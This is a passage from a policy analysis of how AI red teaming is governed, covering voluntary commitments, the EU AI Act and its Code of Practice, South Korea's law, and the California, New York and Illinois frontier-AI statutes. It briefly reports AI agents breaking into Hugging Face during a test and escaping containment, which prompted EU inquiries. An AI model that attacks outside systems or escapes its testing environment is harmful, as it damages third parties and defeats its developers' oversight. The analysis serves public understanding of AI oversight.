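A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have tested its models without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, outside the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish proof. That defence is weak for red teaming because the White House text includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. Google and Meta earned points for both internal and external red teaming, but neither earned the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing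 used to decide on deployment. However, a zero does not always mean that a company broke a promise. Some signatories largely do not develop models, and a company that released nothing within the scope of the commitments had no red teaming to report.

High scores need similar caution, because they show which companies could document the promised conduct but not how much of it the commitments caused. OpenAI received full marks for red teaming, but it had begun recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, 11 months before it signed the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69% across all the indicators, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

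In an earlier review, which Wang and colleagues summarise, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done by the first anniversary of the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. It found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Its more favourable picture of red teaming is unsurprising, because it relied partly on the companies' own answers and covered only the early signatories. Both studies predate the models that companies now sell, and neither covers the Hiroshima, Seoul or Chinese promises.

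### The case for commitments

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The seven companies made theirs four months after GPT-4 came out, while the European Union did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. Voluntary commitments can also cover practices that nobody yet knows how to regulate. The White House text describes red teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches without designing everything around legal risk.

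Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. Mistral is in Paris, Samsung in Suwon, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu in Beijing, so no single legislature has the authority over all four that it has over a company at home. All four signed the same text in Seoul. It refers to testing by each company's own government, so it does not require any country to accept a foreign inspector.

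Governments can turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements. Four of the five risk areas in the White House text reappeared three months later in the reporting duty of Executive Order 14110. By then the companies had publicly accepted that these were reasonable things to test for. The signatories of the 2026 Accord likewise accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such requirements may not last, though, since the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place longer than the order that had built on them.

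### The case against

Companies can easily sign promises this vague, and it is hard to check whether they have kept them. Wang and colleagues ask how much internal or external red teaming the White House wanted, which the text does not specify. They blame ambiguous wording for many of the disagreements between their own scorers, who, unlike the companies, had no commercial interest in the outcome. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws through its bug bounty, but it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems, so on a stricter reading it had done nothing that the commitment asked for.

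Without a penalty, a company can also keep a promise late or not at all. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British government's institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The press could embarrass them, but the institute had no legal means of delaying a release. The least careful developer can also stay out of a voluntary scheme altogether, and its models may be the ones that most need testing.

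The Seoul text also allows a signatory to change its approach, which "may evolve" provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. A developer whose new model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why in a blog post and release the model without breaking that clause. The flexibility is reasonable, since the first thresholds were bound to be crude and companies should be able to correct them. But an outsider would find it hard to tell a correction from a weakened commitment, because the company would write the explanation in both cases.

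These objections apply more strongly to some commitments than to others. A government could remove much of the vagueness without passing a law, by specifying who tests, for how long and what evidence would show that the test took place. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, including a public report six months after signing on what each company did and whether it had changed anything as a result. They point to a web page where Anthropic matches each of its promises to the actions it has taken. The lack of a penalty and the freedom to withdraw are harder to fix because they are what makes a commitment voluntary. The Accord came a year after those recommendations and does not require a public report.

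## The European Union's duty to conduct adversarial testing

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to conduct adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(a) states this duty in part of one sentence, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises compliance with both, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect the duty.

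### Article 55, clause by clause

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, wherever the provider is based, if the model is on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. CSET (2025) gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. A model can also qualify if it significantly affects the EU market for other reasons, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

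The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. All four of CSET's examples were on the market before then, so the duty applies first to their successors.

Covered providers must evaluate a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For red teaming, "standardised" has little to refer to yet, because ISO/IEC has not finished its red-teaming standard. In practice, whether a provider's red teaming meets the requirement therefore depends mostly on whether it reflects the state of the art.

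Article 55 requires the evaluation to include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Unlike the reporting duty in Biden's order, it makes running no tests a breach. A company that tests its model thoroughly but keeps no record also breaches it. The duty applies to the model, so testing only a finished chatbot is arguably not enough, because the chatbot's filters may stop an attack before it reaches the model.

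The testing must aim at systemic risks, but the clause does not specify how many testers to use, how long to test or what result the model must achieve. Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider cannot simply file a bad result and carry on.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description is stricter than the Act's wording, since recital 114 accepts internal or external testing. The code is closer to her description, because it expects providers to use independent external evaluators unless they can justify doing without them.

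The duty becomes more demanding as models improve because testing must reflect the "state of the art". In 2023, a tester could ask a model for malicious code and have an expert read the answer. During a test in July 2026, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asking the models single questions would probably not have revealed this ability, so a provider that still relied on that method would struggle to call its testing state of the art.

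The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase with some flexibility. It accepts a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. For example, if a model cannot write working software, a simple benchmark may be enough to rule out the risk of cyber attack. Under the chapter, a material improvement in testing methods may also be a reason to revise the assessment of a model already on the market.

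Somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. The chapter defines a related term, "best practice", as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time. Providers therefore strongly influence the standard by which the AI Office will judge them, at least until it publishes more guidance or tests models itself.

### What signing the code changes

Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models, and only the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty.

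CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. The chapter itself uses weaker wording, stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory's testing fell short of the law.

A company that does not sign the code has the same duty and must show by other means that it has met it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that such a company can also expect more information requests and must supply more detail. The code is likely to influence these companies too, because it is the fullest public indication of what the Commission considers adequate.

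The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, bringing that chapter's total to 22. But the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models above the systemic-risk line. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are also missing from the list, although all three have promised safety testing elsewhere.

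### One model, from notification to retest

Suppose a company that has signed the code notifies the Commission on 1 June 2027 that a model in training will pass 10^25 FLOP. It plans to start selling the model in Europe on 1 September. The main deadlines would be these:

| Step | Deadline under the code | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before market entry | 29 June 2027 |
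| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirmation | 6 July 2027 |
| Finish the full risk assessment, including tests | Before market entry | 31 August 2027 |
| Send the Model Report | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | 1 September, or 22 September 2027 |
| Update the report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 1 March 2028 |
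| Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months after market entry | 1 September 2028 |

During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more users get access to the model. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the chapter's standards for testers.

The full assessment starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory adds any other systemic risks it finds, then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network.

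The next step is testing, some of which must be open-ended so that testers can look for behaviour nobody predicted. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues lists red teaming only as an example of a method, alongside benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations. A signatory still can't leave it out, because the Act requires adversarial testing. Under the chapter, safeguards should also withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, which would be hard to demonstrate without trying both.

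The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. Otherwise, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access, and repeats the assessment.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. On testing, the report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
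- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had;
- any available reports by external evaluators, or a justification for using none;
- the safeguards' known limitations, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

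The samples let officials read what the model wrote instead of relying on the company's score. But if one answer in 50 were dangerous, five random samples would include no dangerous answers about 90% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that it needs them.

The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. It can send the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on sale if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it does not have to include the detailed test results. In the example, customers could have been using the model for three weeks before any official saw those results.

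The public sees less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for limiting outside scrutiny this way. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a thorough test from a weak one with a good report.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for testing and publishing in good faith, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company does not have to give this access if the model meets the chapter's test for being as safe as an earlier one.

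The code is clearer than the Act about when a changed model needs new tests. If a deliberate change undermines the company's reasons for calling the risks acceptable, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. Giving the model new tools or more computing power at the time of use can undermine those reasons even without retraining. A serious incident can also require an update, even if it involved another company's similar model.

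### What the Commission can do

The AI Office's first choice for checking whether a company complies is to hold "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It held these dialogues during the year before its powers took effect, but an official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

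If dialogue fails, the Commission can formally request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the same access as the developer's employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

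When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This rule addresses a weakness of private red teaming, where the tester often depends on the developer for work. The rule may be hard to apply, since the people most experienced in attacking these models have often worked for the companies that make them.

The Commission can then order a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This is the closest the European system comes to stopping a release, and it works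 only if the Commission knows about the danger in time.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the same maximum applies to companies that ignore a request for information, answer it misleadingly or obstruct an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

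### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a step before a possible formal investigation.

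According to Mondaq, the requests to the 30 companies concerned copyright and their failure to publish summaries of their training data, so that figure is not a good measure of how many companies had to explain their red teaming. A separate set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. By early November the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

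In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this request as the first test of enforcement. On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that it had learned of some from the press.

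Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a breach, a corrective order or a fine.

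Any case will have to settle whether the Act applies to accidents during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

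On the official's reading, a developer could run a badly secured test without breaking the Act as long as the model did not get out. The Commission may have a better argument against companies that signed the code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because its Safety and Security chapter covers risks during development as well as after sale. But the code is voluntary, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself.

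The AI Office's size is another reason for doubt. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, more than the whole office had in July.

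Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems the only realistic course, because a team of 38 can read Model Reports and question the companies that wrote them but could not red-team every new version from every large developer. For most releases, the Commission will depend on testing that companies conduct or pay for.

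### South Korea's broader but lighter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses training compute to decide which systems need special safety measures. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

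The duty covers a system's whole life, including the period before release, but the Act does not specifically require red teaming or make release depend on a test result. A company could assess its risks with benchmarks and expert opinion and argue that it had complied. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a company that can pay for 10^26 FLOP of training. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

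## US state laws on publishing and auditing safety tests

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to publish how they test their models and to follow what they published. Illinois also requires an outside audit. A developer breaks these laws if it publishes nothing, misreports what it did or departs from its own plan, but it largely decides how demanding that plan is. The European Union instead requires the testing itself, so a developer that never attacks its model breaks the law there.

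The California and New York statutes refer to "assessments" of catastrophic risk and don't mention red teaming or adversarial testing. An assessment can be an expert attack on a model or a fixed list of questions. Illinois modelled much of its law on these two statutes.

The three laws apply to the same group of companies. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear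 weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping control.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The enacted law omits several of SB 1047's requirements, including safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

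AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Those closest to red teaming are:

- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
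- reviewing the results before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The act does not specify a threshold, a method or a number of testers. A company could probably satisfy the clause on third parties by describing a very modest role for them. But because the act requires the company to "comply with" its framework, the state can enforce the company's own description of its testing.

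The act lets a company change that description without anyone's approval, but the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that was running late could therefore shorten its planned red teaming, release the model two weeks later and publish the change and its justification two weeks after that.

The developer must publish a transparency report at or before release. For smaller frontier developers, this is little more than a product description, with the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part and any other steps they took under the framework. A large developer could lawfully report that no third-party evaluators took part if that was true and its framework had not promised any. A system card that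 contains all the required information can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removes and keep the full version for five years.

The public therefore gets summaries, whereas the EU's code of practice also requires a much fuller report to the AI Office. A company could write that its testers "did not find significant uplift in biology" without releasing any prompts or answers, so a specialist couldn't judge whether the testers had asked the right questions.

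SB 53 deals sensibly with early access and internal use, which both complicate the definition of release. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so early access for trusted business partners counts. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so outside red teamers can start work before the report is due. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

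The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but its only evidence is that an employee with no training in biology questioned the model for an afternoon. The company may sincerely believe the claim, but a court could find the belief unreasonable. The act sets no standard for the testing itself, so the exception is one of the few places where a judge might have to consider whether the testing was good enough.

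Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about its model's risks breaks the act but doesn't face this fine.

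Employees may be a better check than fines. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. These staff would often include a company's own red teamers. A tester who knows the company skipped half of the planned attacks is much more likely to expose a false report than an outsider who has only read the summary.

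### New York's dropped release bar

New York's legislature passed a more demanding law in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to describe "in detail" how they would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The testing procedure had to cover what could happen if someone misused the model, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another model.

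The developer would also have had to record its tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Such records would have made a weak test much easier to recognise than a published summary does. For instance, an investigator who repeated the procedure could have seen that the testers had tried each attack only once.

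The bill then barred a developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its definition of "deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and evaluation. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court for an injunction, which could in principle have stopped a release.

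Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire earlier article with one that follows California's text closely, often word for word. It removed the release bar and the requirement for replicable test records. Internal use no longer counts as deployment, although developers must report on its risks. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the clause on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

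| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on testing | Publish a framework and follow it | Describe tests in detail and keep replicable records | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
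| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The original bill's release bar would have given test results a legal consequence. A finding that a model gives expert help with nerve agents would have been strong evidence that releasing it was illegal. A company could not have escaped the bar by skipping the tests, because the bar depended on the model's danger, not on what the company knew about it. Under the amended law, a developer could make the same finding, publish it accurately and release the model anyway, provided its framework allowed this.

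However, there were reasonable arguments against the bar. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a company would have had to guess how a court might weigh a small chance of disaster against the model's benefits. The replicable records could also have become evidence against the developer that kept them. A company with a thorough red team would have produced more of that evidence than a careless competitor, even though the law was meant to encourage testing. Legislators removed the bar, although they could have reduced both problems by defining the risk more closely and protecting companies that tested well and acted on the results.

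The amended act is slightly stricter than California's in other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, so a page of general principles might not comply. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask companies for more information about their testing, though probably not to order a particular red-team exercise.

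The only remaining condition on release is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and paying its share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, has tried to restore some of what it lost. In May 2026 he introduced a bill to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026). Another of his bills deals with outside verifiers who would check whether a company complies with its framework (New York State Senate).

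### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois has enacted a law for verifying that AI developers follow their published frameworks. The legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York already required developers to publish frameworks but had no clear mechanism for verifying compliance.

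From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the conditions: the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, and must cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The White House Accord does not require such publication.

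The auditor examines the company's procedure, and only indirectly the model. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". If a framework promises that three outside biologists will spend four weeks attacking each new model, the auditor can look for the contracts, the logs and the biologists' report, and ask whether managers read the report before they approved the release. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", almost any test will satisfy it. An auditor who suspects that the biologists missed something has no clear duty under the statute to attack the model.

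The requirement for technical competence allows for a more thorough audit. A developer might promise in its framework that safeguards will withstand skilled attackers, and a competent auditor could reasonably decide that records alone don't show this. But the audits are annual and don't have to take place before a release. A developer that releases a model in February 2028 might not receive its audit report until December, after customers have used the model for ten months.

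The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Rules against financial interests and conditional fees remove the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's provisions on competence and conflicts as detailed. These provisions will matter most in the first years, when few firms will have both the skills and the independence to do the audits.

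California's September 2026 measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, began in 2025 as bills about who should do this kind of checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, set rules on conflicts of interest, and given the public a way to report misconduct.

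The original SB 813 could have given outsiders more access to the model, because a certifying body might have required red teaming for its certificate. The legal protection that came with certification would also have made lenient certifiers attractive to developers. AB 1405, as introduced, concerned auditors' conduct and did not require developers to hire an auditor. Such rules make an existing audit more trustworthy, but other laws or contracts still determine what it covers.

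### What developers have published

The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Releases in 2025 support this. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

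Companies were free to do this when the only rules were voluntary. Since January 2026, a large developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has had to publish its report by the time of release, so publishing a card three weeks late would be a violation. OpenAI's explanation would also be held to a firmer standard, because the act defines a frontier model by training compute, not by the company's own view. But developers seldom publish their compute figures, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a missing report was required.

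Updates are even harder to police. A company must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but it describes in its own framework how it decides when a change is that large. A developer could therefore release a series of small upgrades that add up to a much more capable model without publishing new results.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyber attack. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

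That dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own framework. If the framework had been vaguer, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about, so every developer has a reason to make its promises less specific. A minimum standard for frameworks, like the one Gounardes has proposed, would weaken that incentive, but an Illinois-style audit would not.

An allegation by a watchdog does not establish a violation. To recover a penalty, the attorney general must bring a civil action. Through December 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. Outsiders have little official information about how the state is using it, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summaries of incidents and employee reports are not due until 2027.

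In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. *Trust but Verify* defends the law's design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their methods and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The study presents this as a way to avoid both the risk of fixing bad rules in place by acting too early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. The disclosures should also give legislators better evidence for later laws. This is a good argument for starting with publication while methods of attack are still changing quickly.

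SB 53 is much weaker on verification. It lets the Office of Emergency Services receive summaries and review incident reports, but gives it no power to test a model or order a company to repeat a poor test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and do not think SB 53 should be the final law on the subject. Several contributors to their study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. Those ties are a reason for some caution about the study's sympathy for the law, but the study discloses them and they do not make its reasoning wrong.

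Critics doubt that the law can rely so heavily on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text supports its point, because an official who sees only a summary will notice a missing report much sooner than a misleading one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

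### A weak red team, truthfully reported

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised in its framework to "conduct red teaming for catastrophic risks before each major release" and to involve outsiders "where appropriate". To test its new model, it gives two employees who know little about biology or computer security two afternoons with the ordinary chatbot. They type in some dangerous requests, the model refuses, and they stop. The company publishes a report stating exactly who tested the model, for how long and with what access, and that no outsiders took part. It releases the model the same day.

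The company has probably broken no law in California, because it published a framework, did what the framework promised and described the test honestly. The same would probably be true in New York from January 2027. The state could object that the framework wasn't detailed enough, but the company could answer by describing its two afternoons of testing in more detail. In Illinois, an auditor in 2028 could find that the company had substantially complied.

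If the framework had promised four weeks of attacks by outside experts, the company would have broken all three laws once they were in force, even though the test was no worse. If the report had called the exercise "extensive", the attorney general could argue that it was misleading. If the company had concluded from the two afternoons of testing that the model posed no catastrophic risk, it would have to show that the conclusion was reasonable, and would struggle to do so.

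The developer would have been in a weaker position under New York's original bill. It would have had to describe a testing procedure capable of evaluating the risk, including the risk from modified versions of the model, and two afternoons of testing a chatbot would be very unlikely to meet that requirement. The bill would also have made it illegal to release an unreasonably dangerous model, even if the developer reported its tests honestly. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator could also object directly to such limited testing, because the Act requires adversarial testing to reflect the state of the art.

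An honest report of a weak test still has some value. If customers, journalists and rival companies read that two unqualified employees spent two afternoons testing the model, the embarrassment might push the company to do better next time. But SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. The company could lawfully leave out those details and write that its internal red team found no catastrophic risk, as long as a court would consider that statement reasonable and not misleading.

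## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each have a public body that tests AI models before release if the developer agrees. Neither body can forbid a release. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls, which do not depend on test results, to force Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its launch. That case has strengthened demands, including from Anthropic, for a review process with published rules.

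### How a government test works

Testing begins with an agreement between the government and the developer. CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not name the earlier partners or describe what changed.

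The developer then supplies the model. CAISI often gets a version with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can test the model's abilities, and it has also tested the safeguards themselves.

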